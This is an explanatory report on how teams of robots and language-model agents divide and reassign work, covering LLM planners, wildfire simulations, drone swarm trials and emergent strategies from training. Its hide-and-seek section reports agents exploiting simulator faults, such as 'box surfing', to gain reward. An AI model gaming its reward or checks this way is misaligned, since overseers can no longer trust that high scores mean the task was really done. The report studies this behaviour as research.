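| Method | Robot removed | Robot added | Area closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search planner | 44% | 23% | 12% |
| CoELA with GPT-4o | 61% | 76% | 77% |
| DynaHMRC with GPT-4o | 60% | 77% | 85% |
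| DynaHMRC with a small, specially trained model | 79% | 87% | 98% |

In comparisons using the same language model, the election and group discussions made almost no difference when a robot disappeared or joined, but they helped when an area closed. The bigger gains came from the small model, which Yu and colleagues had trained on about 30,000 examples from successful runs of the same kinds of task. A rescue fleet would probably need its own training data to benefit similarly.

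Individual results also vary widely. With GPT-4o, DynaHMRC completed every sorting task after one team lost its mobile arm, but only a third after another team lost its drone. Batches were small, with nine runs per setting in the tests without any change, so some of this variation is chance.

COHERENT is a central planner in which one language model issues every action for every robot. When the goal changed midway for teams with three types of robot, DynaHMRC with GPT-4o completed 74% of tasks, compared with 36% for COHERENT.

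In these tests, only the fixed arm was allowed to put objects in their final place. Nobody told the robots this, so they learned the rule by breaking it and receiving an error message. A mission leader might object, because a first violation wastes a few steps in a simulator but could injure someone near a damaged wall. A real fleet would need to be given such limits before it set off.

### Larger teams and a spreading fire

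CoELA did far worse when there were more agents and the situation kept changing. *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) presents a simulated wildfire in which firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters have to work together. Wind, slope and moisture determine how the fire spreads, and each agent sees only part of the map. Hyun and colleagues tested CoELA and three other ways of organising language-model agents, all with GPT-4o, in a 410-run experiment.

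All four methods could divide up simple work. The best, CAMON, has a leader that assigns tasks, and its agents can pass leadership on during the mission. Its team cut all 18 marked trees on a small map and an average of 72 out of 75 on a larger one. The team also brought all three civilians to safety when it knew where they were. No method rescued any civilians when the team had to find them first, whether there were five or ten.

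Firefighting scores count the trees burned plus 20 points for every agent lost, so a lower total is better. With eight firefighters and a fire at a known location, doing nothing averaged 520 points, and all four methods did worse, averaging between 593 and 636. The smallest gap, 74 points, equals the penalty for losing almost four of the eight firefighters. Totals varied by nearly 200 points from run to run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On the two levels where the agents had to find the fire first, every method scored exactly the same as doing nothing.

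In several of the failures, the teams did not reassign tasks when they needed to. When the fire crossed a planned line, most agents carried on with the old plan, and the fire often destroyed them. Leaders sent several agents to cut the same tree. In one of the methods without a leader, every agent tried to direct the whole operation, and they repeated vague instructions to each other without settling on anything. On the hardest level, which combined firefighting with rescue, no team got far enough to have to choose between the two.

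CoMuRoS looks much stronger in a written benchmark with around 20 robots per scenario, where an expert judged 91% of its plans correct when it used its best model. But the benchmark evaluates only the plans, not their execution, and in the wildfire a plan that is sensible when an agent makes it can be dangerous ten steps later. CoMuRoS also recovered the green object with GPT-4o, the same model that failed in the wildfire, so the difficulty comes at least partly from the number of agents and the pace of events.

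Hyun and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the scores probably understate what such teams can do today, by an unknown amount. The amount of text the model has to read depends less on its ability. In the method that pooled all the agents' observations, it grew with the square of the team's size.

### Trials outside the laboratory

Microsoft and Johns Hopkins APL, a US research laboratory, have demonstrated MAESTRO, a language-model planner that directs robots of different types. A researcher told it to search an area and find a cold bag. MAESTRO identified the robot with a thermal camera, worked out its distance from the bag, moved it into position and read the bag's temperature. APL reports similar outdoor tests with drones and ground robots. Its account describes how MAESTRO first picks a robot, but doesn't give the number of runs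 or any example of one robot taking over another's job. APL calls the demonstration an initial proof of concept.

Recent military trials have mostly involved drones alone, unlike DARPA's earlier OFFSET exercises, which combined drones with ground robots. A 2026 trial in India closely matches the example fleet's handover of a search strip. According to Business Standard, the drone maker DroneVerse and the software company Tashi Network tested several teams of drones in the Delhi region over 72 hours. In a simulated search and rescue, the drones divided the area among themselves, and when one had to return to base with a low battery, the others took over its share. The drones constantly exchanged their state, intentions and tasks, so the reassignment did not depend on a control station.

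The companies claim the trial proves their fleet can keep working when links fail. But a drone that flies home with a low battery is an easier case than one that loses its link, because it can announce its departure. The test area was also small, at 20,000 square metres (about three football pitches), and the report does not give the number of runs or failures.

In another part of the trial, drones searched for targets in a simulated attack and needed an operator's approval before going further. So the companies let the drones redistribute search work freely but required an operator's consent for an attack.

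Britain has given its army a test bed of eight drones. The army has experimented with it for eight weeks and plans more trials in 2026 and 2027, according to Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory. Two groups of companies supplied competing systems, one led by BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition. A minister quoted by Forces News said the first phase ended in April 2026. In the same month, Janes reported on an eight-drone test by Applied Intuition.

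*Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*, an izvestia.kiev.ua article relaying a report in The Telegraph, describes one such test. Two drones scouted ahead over Welsh countryside while the other six tracked targets that stood in for an armoured column. After an operator gave permission, the drones carried out a simulated bombing. RBC-Ukraine reports that Applied Intuition made more than 200 test flights, but Dstl's account describes no drone that changed role in the air, so the flights cannot be counted as evidence of reassignment.

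Ukraine offers examples from combat, though they are small and much of the information comes from manufacturers. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes a group of one scout and two bombers, made by the Ukrainian company Swarmer, that reportedly had its first success in September 2025. An operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers attack it automatically. Swarmer claims to have tested groups of up to 25. In another Ukrainian system, Pasika, drones fly to a set area and circle until an operator gives them targets. Both systems save the operator work, but neither description includes a drone taking over another's role.

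Auterion, an American company that supplies drone software to Ukraine, says that with its software, if a group loses a drone, another automatically takes over the lost drone's target, according to its head, Lorenz Meier. The Straits Times reports only that this may already be in use in Ukraine.

The Russian V2U attack drone follows a cruder rule. Each drone has a different wing colour that marks its place in a queue. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it attacks the first one's target. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may move up the queue too early, and the drones behind it follow.

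*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that current technology is best described as one operator with many machines. It finds no use of swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. An earlier British trial was similar, with three operators for 20 drones, Janes reports. Some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because radio networks are hard to scale up for larger groups.

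NASA has worked on fleets that organise themselves in space, where delays make remote control difficult. The four small satellites of its Starling mission, launched in 2023, exchanged observations and decided on board which navigation signals to record next. Its CADRE project built three small lunar rovers that elect a leader to divide up their exploration. The machines in each fleet share one design, so any of them can replace any other. Substitution is harder in a mixed fleet, because the replacement may have different abilities from the machine it replaces.

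### How the cases compare

| Case | What triggered the change | Who decided | Fixed beforehand | Trials | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMuRoS, dropped object | A robot saw the object fall | Central language model | Skills, list of abilities, replanning instructions | 9 of 10 succeeded | Borate and colleagues |
| CoMuRoS, missed ball | The arm's camera detected the miss | Central language model, which gave the job to a person | As above, plus the meeting point | 5 of 5 succeeded | Borate and colleagues |
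| LLM-HBT, café | The bottle was out of the arm's reach | Central language model | Actions, with their conditions and effects | 10 of 10 succeeded | Wang and colleagues |
| DynaHMRC, simulation | A robot left or joined, or an area closed | Elected leader for the plan, each robot for its own actions | Lists of actions, a single election | 60% to 98% on average, depending on model and change | Yu and colleagues |
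| MAESTRO | No mid-mission change reported | Central language model chose the first robot | Not reported | Not reported | Johns Hopkins APL |
| Delhi search trial | Low battery | The drones together | The area to search | 72 hours, number of runs not reported | The two companies, in Business Standard |
| British test bed | No mid-mission change reported | An operator approves any attack | Human control of lethal force | Eight weeks by the army, over 200 flights by one supplier | Dstl, RBC-Ukraine |
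| Swarmer, Ukraine | The operator finds a target | The operator chooses the target, the bombers attack | One scout and two bombers | Not reported | The Straits Times, partly from the company |
| Auterion | Loss of a drone | The drones' software | Order of the targets | Not reported | The company, in The Straits Times |

Very few of these trials combine physical robots and independent software agents in one fleet. CoMuRoS, the café test of LLM-HBT, and MAESTRO come closest, but in all three the separate software agent is the manager, which assigns jobs and has no job of its own that a robot could take over. Cardoso and Ralha also propose a software coordinator, which groups different robots into coalitions as conditions change.

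In the example fleet, a fuller exchange might begin when the computer on ground robot A can't keep up with its camera. The mapping program would take over searching A's pictures for people, and A would only have to drive. None of the trials tested this kind of handover. CoMuRoS and LLM-HBT together report 25 counted physical runs in which a program passed work to another machine or to a person, and 24 of them succeeded. Each run involved a single problem that the researchers had set up.

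## Can robot teams find strategies their designers did not specify?

They can, and in simulation they regularly do. Engineers decide what each robot can sense and do, define a score for the team's result, and let a program search for behaviour that scores well. This search can produce new skills as well as new combinations of skills, whereas in the CoMuRoS trials a language model only combined skills that engineers had supplied. There is less evidence from physical robots. A strategy that works in a simulator may fail on real machines, with unfamiliar teammates, or in a building with a different layout.

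### How evolution found a division of labour

Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, gave four simulated robots the task of carrying items from the top of a slope to a nest at the bottom. The robots climbed at a tenth of their normal speed, but an item dropped on the slope slid down to an area at the foot called the cache. The set-up mimics how some leafcutter ants cut leaves in a tree and drop them while others carry them home.

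The designers fixed the actions and sensory information that rules could combine. A robot could head towards the items, head towards the nest or wander at random, and it could pick up or drop an item. It could sense which part of the arena it was in and whether it was carrying anything. An example of a rule is "when on the slope with an item, drop it with probability 0.8". The score was the number of items that reached the nest in 5,000 seconds, with no credit for dropping items or for specialising.

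The search began with 100 random sets of rules, and the early teams collected almost nothing. All four robots in a team ran the same set. The program simulated each team three times and chose parents for the next generation at random, with each team's chance proportional to the number of items it collected. It then made new sets of rules by sometimes splicing two parents together and by adding small random changes, and it kept the best 5% unchanged. One full search ran for 2,000 generations, which took 600,000 simulated missions, or about 95 years of robot time.

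In 13 of 22 such searches, the final teams brought back most of their items in two stages, with one robot dropping an item and another collecting it. No robot had a permanent job. Robots moved down to collect items as the cache filled up, and a robot that found the cache empty continued up to the source. The rules could have used memory to imitate the response thresholds of insect colonies, but no search produced that mechanism.

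The best evolved team brought back 135 items on average, compared with 144 for a team of two droppers and two collectors that the researchers had programmed by hand. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the other searches got stuck on teams in which each robot carried its own items the whole way. On flat ground, where splitting the work would have saved no time, no search produced a division of labour. The designers had not specified the roles, but they had built an arena in which roles were useful and had given the robots a way to recognise the cache.

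The evolved rules also worked well in a larger team. When Ferrante and colleagues tested the eight best sets of rules in teams of 20 robots, in an arena enlarged to match, the teams collected 4.4 times as much as teams of four.

### Hide-and-seek and the flaws of a simulator

Reinforcement learning runs a similar loop but usually improves a single policy little by little. After each batch of attempts, the training program adjusts the policy to favor actions that brought more reward than expected. If two teams train against each other, every improvement by one team gives the other a new problem to solve, so the task gets harder without further work from the designers.

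Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested this in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place. At each time step the hiders received +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, and nobody scored during that time. Agents were also penalized for straying too far outside the arena, but they received no reward for using boxes or ramps.

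At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together into shelters and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump into the shelters. The hiders soon began moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that it had not known the simulator supported some of these strategies.

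Agents could ride a box, or "box surf", because they could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. If an agent held on to the box underneath it, the box moved too, as if a person could move a cart by standing in it and pulling on the sides. Baker and colleagues report that the agents were very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies of this kind. Using a clever tactic and exploiting a simulator fault both earn points, so the reward does not distinguish between them. In a rescue fleet, some shortcuts would also work against the mission.

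The agents' skills were hard to reuse. The researchers gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of object, and on most of these the trained agents did slightly better than untrained ones. One task, building a shelter around a cylinder, closely resembled what the hiders had been doing for millions of games. On that task, the trained agents learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch and ended up at the same level.

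### Searching without a target

Novelty search rewards a behaviour for being different from those already found, without aiming for a target. It therefore suits an engineer who wants to know what a group of robots might do rather than how to make it do one thing.

Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, applied it to 24 simulated robots with very simple programs. The basic program is just four numbers: the left and right wheel speeds when the robot sees another robot ahead, and the two speeds when it doesn't. All the robots run the same program.

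For each candidate program, the computer simulates the swarm and condenses the robots' final tracks into a small picture. A neural network turns the picture into five numbers, so that behaviours that look alike get similar numbers. A person helps train the network by sorting a small sample of pictures into types. The novelty score is the average distance from the new behaviour to the k most similar ones found so far. If k is 3 and those three lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.4. Programs with high scores become parents of the next generation. Once the search has found several behaviours of one type, another of that type gets a low score, which steers the search towards other types. At the end, the computer sorts the behaviours into 12 or 16 groups and presents one example of each.

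With one sensor per robot, Mattson and Brown's method found all six behaviours that researchers already knew. With a second sensor, the experiments produced two patterns that nobody had reported for robots this simple. In one, a ring of robots circles inside a larger ring. In the other, the robots follow a closed loop with inward bends. Of these two, the method found only the nested rings. The bent loop turned up once among 160 randomly chosen programs, and occasionally in searches that used an older, hand-designed measure of similarity. An engineer who runs such a search and finds nothing alarming therefore can't conclude that the fleet has no other behaviours.

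Groups that mix types of robot have more behaviors to discover. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) reports 23 distinct patterns in simulated swarms with two types of robot, 18 of them new for robots of this kind. New patterns are not necessarily useful, so a person still has to decide whether they would help on a mission.

### Learned tactics in races and ball games

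More recent work has trained drones, which have to manage difficult flight and tactics at the same time. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones to race each other with a reward for winning. The usual method trains one drone alone and rewards its progress along the course. The racing drones learned to fly close to their physical limits, overtake and block, although the reward covered none of these directly. The approach outperformed the usual method in simulation and on physical drones, especially with obstacles. Because the drones were rivals, the races are evidence of learned tactics but not of teamwork.

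Team tactics have appeared mainly in simulated games. For example, Baker and colleagues cite work by Liu et al. in which simulated football players learned to pass and intercept the ball.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of three simulated drones with rackets to play volleyball, returning the ball within three hits. The drones first learned seven skills the designers had chosen (serve, receive, pass, set, attack, hover and go to a position), each with its own detailed reward. The researchers then froze the skills and trained a strategy network that assigns each drone a skill whenever a racket hits the ball or the ball crosses the net. Finally, they trained the strategy and the skills together, rewarding the drones for winning and for touching the ball, and penalizing them if a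 skill changed too much from its earlier form.

In this last stage, drones began to switch between passing and attacking, and the team adopted specialised formations. It also learned the "dump" shot, in which a team skips the set and the attack and sends the ball straight into the opponents' court. The reward did not explicitly include any of these tactics. Teams from the last stage won 71.5% of games against teams from the second stage and 71% against a team with hand-written rules.

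The designers had still supplied much of the strategy, since skills such as "set" and "attack" already give a team the basic structure of human volleyball. The new tactics appeared when training could change the skills as well as choose among them. An engineer who wants a fleet to stay predictable could therefore freeze the skills before the mission and accept somewhat weaker performance.

These matches took place in a simulator. *VolleyBots* (2025), which introduced the game and its simulator, reports that policies trained there can run directly on physical drones. It presents this as a demonstration of feasibility, so role switching and the dump shot remain results from simulation.

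### Leaders nobody appointed

Training can also give a team an informal hierarchy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles to a target. The agents gained points for pushing the box, moving it closer and reaching the target, and lost points for collisions and leaving the area, but gained none for leading or following.

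The researchers identified leaders by calculating each agent's sensitivity to every other agent, meaning how much its action would change if the other agent's position or speed changed slightly. An agent's influence is the others' total sensitivity to it minus its total sensitivity to them. Suppose agents 2 and 3 have sensitivities of 3 and 2 to agent 1, and agent 1 has a sensitivity of 1 to each of them. Agent 1's influence is then 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3.

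In one 50-step run, agent 1, which started directly behind the box, had the most influence while the team pushed straight ahead. Agent 2 had the most while the team steered the box through a gap and turned left, and agent 1 took over again for the final stretch. When the researchers moved the target to the right, agent 3 led the turn. The researchers repeated the training with six different random starting points. With the target on the left, leadership shifted in three of the trained teams and agent 1 led throughout in the other three, so the reward alone did not determine which kind of team the training produced.

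The claim that hierarchies always emerge is weaker than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues count any difference in influence as a hierarchy. Three calculated values will almost never be equal, so nearly any team would count as having one. High influence also doesn't imply authority, since an agent that the others are avoiding would score highly too. The shifts between phases are more informative. They occurred because a fixed policy responded to changes in the positions of the agents and the box. Chen and colleagues attribute the shifts partly to learning during the task, but the agents' networks had already finished training.

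### From simulator to hardware

Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, counted how many behaviours from a novelty search work on physical robots. They used eight small wheeled robots that cost about $80 each. Before searching, they adapted the simulator to the robots. The real robots often failed to detect each other at their top speed of 20 centimetres a second, so the researchers limited the simulated ones to 9 centimetres a second. They also crashed real robots into each other and into walls, and added friction to the simulator until its collisions looked like the real ones. Where changing the robots was easier, they did that instead, adding bumpers and a better distance sensor. The general idea is to make the simulated robots slightly less capable than the real ones, so that the search can't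 rely on abilities the real ones lack.

The searches in the adapted simulator produced 30 programs with a recognisable group behaviour. Without any adjustment, 20 of them worked on the real robots at the first attempt and 27 within three. With a simulator that lacked almost all of the adapted simulator's corrections, only 4 of 18 programs worked at the first attempt and 5 within three.

Like box surfing, two other behaviours depended on faults in the uncorrected simulator, and they never worked on the real robots. In one, the robots slid along the walls, which real friction prevented. In the other, they milled around a common centre, which led to head-on collisions that real robots could not slip out of.

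A test succeeded if the swarm as a whole formed the right pattern, even when individual robots strayed from their simulated paths. Researchers already knew the three patterns that worked, which were spreading out, gathering together and circling in a ring. The experiment therefore supports the method of transferring patterns from simulation to physical robots, but it did not test the newly discovered patterns from the earlier simulations on physical robots.

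Another approach is to model the physics in more detail. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a pursuing drone and an evading drone against each other in a simulator that includes air drag, motor speeds and delays in transmitting commands. A more detailed simulation takes more computing time per run, which is a problem for a novelty search that has to test thousands of programs.

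Pasumarti and colleagues found that drones trained by racing transferred to the real world more reliably than drones trained alone with the same simulator, random variations and hardware. This may be because an opponent keeps forcing a drone off its ideal line, so it practises recovering from more situations.

### New partners, team sizes and surroundings

Agents that train together develop habits that depend on one another. For example, ground robot A may come to rely on drone C's scouting. If an unfamiliar drone replaces C and sweeps its strip instead, A may wait at a junction for a signal that never comes. This problem can be worse when A has adapted more closely to C.

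Changing a team's size can cause a more basic failure, because many learned policies have a fixed number of inputs, divided among the teammates, and cannot take in data from an added robot. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (Seraj, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy for two ground vehicles and three drones, which engineers might have to retrain from scratch for three ground vehicles and one drone. The paper's system, HetNet, works with any number of robots of each type. The robots also learn what to send each other in short binary messages. When the researchers added heavy noise to the radio channel, performance fell by less than 5%. They also demonstrated the system on physical robots.

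*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of all three difficulties. Its training method, HOLA, teaches robots to chase targets that move twice as fast as they do. A single robot has little chance of catching one, so the team has to surround its targets or trap them against obstacles. The training rewards performance in the pursuit and penalizes breaking limits such as the safe distance between robots, but the reward does not prescribe a formation.

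HOLA first trains a varied collection of pursuit policies. It then tests them in teams of different sizes and estimates each policy's contribution by averaging what it adds across every possible order in which the policies could join. A new policy trains with partners from this collection, and partners with lower contributions are chosen more often. If three partners have contributions of 6, 3 and 2, the new policy trains with them 17%, 33% and 50% of the time. When enough of the collection performs well with the new policy, HOLA adds it to the collection and repeats the process.

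The researchers tested the result in simulation with partners it had not encountered before, including some that ran hand-written rules. In one set of tests, the team of three stayed the same throughout each run, while in the others robots joined or left midway. The table gives the share of successful runs for the fixed team and the capture rate for the changing teams.

| HOLA's team, with unfamiliar partners | Familiar layout | New layouts |
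|---|---|---|
| Drones, fixed team | 82% | 44% |
| Drones, changing team | about 73% | about 85% |
| Quadrupeds, changing team | 57% | 63% |

HOLA's 82% success rate is good evidence that training with varied partners helps. The next-best method succeeded in 72% of runs, and two methods that train a fixed team reached at most 40%. But when the layout was new as well, HOLA's success rate fell to 44%, and 55% of runs involved a collision. Its lead also almost disappeared, since the next-best method reached 43%, only two fewer successes in 150 runs. For these tests, HOLA had trained with many partners but always with the same arrangement of five obstacles, so it had practised adapting to new partners but not to new layouts.

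The changing teams, by contrast, did better in new layouts than in the familiar one, probably because the new layouts were easier, which makes them a poor test of adaptability. The new layouts had three obstacles instead of one, and Li and colleagues think the extra obstacles made it easier to corner a target. Most of the other methods improved too. The results do show that HOLA's robots can keep working when teammates join or leave, although the quadrupeds had collisions in 33% to 40% of runs. In the example fleet, a collision could disable A or injure someone, so a mission leader could reasonably refuse such a strategy even if it caught more targets.

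Li and colleagues also ran the learned policies on small physical drones and on four-legged robots, without further training. They describe these runs as successful but don't report the number of attempts or the success rate. Twelve cameras tracked the drones in an area of 3.6 by 5 metres, and 50 cameras tracked the four-legged robots. A central computer ran the policy for both and sent commands to each robot about ten times a second. A collapsed warehouse would have neither the cameras nor a dependable link to the computer. The drones and the four-legged robots worked in separate teams, so no robot had to adapt to a teammate with a different kind of body.

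## Do teams of software agents invent their own roles and methods?

A language-model agent can take on a new role as soon as a person or another agent gives it a new paragraph of instructions. It has no wheels or camera that limit it to one kind of work, and a program can start another agent in seconds. Teams of software agents therefore invent roles freely, though the evidence that this improves their work is mixed. New methods are rarer, but in September 2026 a team of about 10,000 agents solved a mathematical problem that had been open for roughly 90 years.

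### Coordinators and peers

In one common arrangement, a coordinating agent plans the work, creates sub-agents as needed, instructs them and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls such a team an "agent swarm", although the coordinator can give each member a different role, set of tools and language model. The Task Manager in CoMuRoS could only choose among the robots in the room, whereas this coordinator also decides how many workers there will be. The sub-agents decide how to carry out their instructions and little else.

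Agents can also divide the work among themselves as peers. They may announce what they intend to do, or look at what others have done and fill a gap. In *AgentFugue* (2026), for example, the agents share their progress through a common hub as they work, and no central planner directs them. Peers can choose their own roles, but a designer still decides how many agents there are, in what order they act and how much of one another's work they can see.

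### Training a coordinator to split work

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, used reinforcement learning to train a coordinator to divide tasks. In each training task, the coordinator can use tools itself or create sub-agents and give them parts of the job. Moonshot trained only the coordinator and froze the sub-agents' models, because a wrong final answer does not show whether the coordinator divided the task badly or a sub-agent did its part badly.

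The reward is λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf, where r_perf scores the final result. The r_parallel term rewards the coordinator for creating sub-agents, since otherwise it can settle into doing everything itself. On its own, that term would also reward creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

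Moonshot also measured time in a way that favours a sensible split of the work. It counted each stage as the coordinator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the coordinator spends one step creating three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 steps, although the coordinator and sub-agents took 53 in total. More help with the two short jobs would not shorten the stage, but splitting the longest into two jobs of 15 steps would cut it to 16.

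The training tasks, such as searching many sources at once, were hard for one agent to finish within its limits, but the prompts never told the coordinator to use sub-agents. So the designers built in a preference for splitting work and left the coordinator to learn when to split it, into how many parts, and what kind of sub-agent each part needed.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the model scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with its swarm. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many items, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On Moonshot's own benchmark, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%, but Moonshot designed those tasks to reward dividing up the work. The limit on steps counts only the slowest branch, so a swarm can do far more total work than a single agent, which may explain some of the improvement.

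According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6. These figures are maximums and don't show that 300 sub-agents do better than 30. Moonshot also hasn't published enough detail for others to fully reproduce the training.

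A coordinator can be useful without assigning any roles. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), coding agents try to improve on earlier solutions to open-ended problems, and the system matched or beat rival methods on 13 of 15 tasks. In a simpler version, the coordinator could only choose which earlier solution the next agent should start from, much as an evolutionary search selects parents. The researchers had to use a stronger model for the coordinator than for the workers, because the workers' model struggled even with that choice.

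### Conventions among peers

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether language-model agents could agree on a name without a coordinator. They repeatedly paired agents at random within groups of 24 to 200. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

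The groups nevertheless settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when agents tested individually showed no preference, so the bias came from their interactions. A large enough minority that kept using a different name could overturn an established convention. The agents were rewarded for agreeing, but nobody specified which name to agree on or how to reach agreement across the group. Picking a name from a list is a much smaller decision than dividing up a mission, though.

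Agents may also agree simply because they run on the same model. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents came online at once to build a game, and 18 gave their copy of the code the same name. Anthropic also asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. Over half built either a program for rendering realistic images or a compiler that can compile itself, even though the agents could talk to one another. Such uniformity helps agents settle on conventions but makes it hard for them to divide labour, which requires them to choose differently.

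### Self-chosen and assigned roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared four ways of organizing a team of agents on the same written tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The table shows the results for eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini. Another language model scored the quality of their work from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | How agents got their roles | Quality |
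|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Each agent saw the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat out | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigned roles and the others worked in parallel | 0.640 |
| Announced intentions | All agents announced a role, then made a final choice | 0.510 |
| Shared history | All agents chose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

With 16 agents and stronger models, agents working in the fixed order again outperformed those under the coordinator, by 12% to 14% with each of three models. Dochkina concludes that agents should choose their own roles within a minimal structure. But the fixed order also let agents build on finished work, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel without seeing each other's results. That difference could explain the whole advantage. Agents did worse than under the coordinator in the two arrangements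 where they chose roles without seeing finished work.

A cleaner comparison varied only whether the roles were free or fixed. With free roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.574 to 0.594, while the score of GLM-5, a weaker model on most of these tasks, fell from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina infers that only strong models benefit from free roles. This is plausible, but the evidence is small differences between two models, scored by a judge that may favour long answers.

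Teams of eight used 5,006 different role names across the experiments, though a new name does not always mean a new way of working. Agents also learned on their own when to do nothing. In a team of 256, about 45% sat idle, and on the simplest tasks the team's work was no better than that of a team of 64.

Anthropic made a similar comparison on a larger project, in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. Some swarms were told to form teams as they saw fit, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive whose orders the other agents had to follow. The instructions made little difference, but all the games were bad, which would hide any benefit from a better arrangement.

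The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged only a small share, often because the changes conflicted. Two newer models merged most of their changes, mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only the newest model in the test, Sonnet 5, both shared files and merged most of its work.

Self-chosen roles looked more useful in a search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to examine. The agents specialised in particular kinds of flaw and built their own tools without being told to. They found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the units in which language models read and write text. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 vulnerabilities using 6.5 million tokens.

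About half of the vulnerabilities the swarm found were outside the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within that code, the two methods cost about the same per vulnerability, so much of the swarm's advantage came from its freedom to look elsewhere. Both methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so together they found more than either did alone.

### When a team beats one agent

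None of these comparisons shows whether a team was worth having. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six sets of tasks and nine models. Teams and single agents had the same average budget of reasoning tokens. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the work as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

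Averaged over all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents, with a mean change of −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could study company filings while another read the news, and the coordinator combined their findings. In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the object in three turns. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting needed doing.

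Kim and colleagues concluded from these results that, as a rule of thumb, extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 further comparisons. The exact threshold is less certain because the effect behind it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six sets of tasks.

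Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gained 18 points from its swarm on a test where it already scored 61% alone, which appears to contradict the rule. But Moonshot had trained the coordinator for the job and did not hold total work equal between the swarm and the single agent. A mission leader with plenty of computing power and little time might reasonably care more about Moonshot's comparison than one that holds work equal.

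Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. Their team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that worked with the database and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

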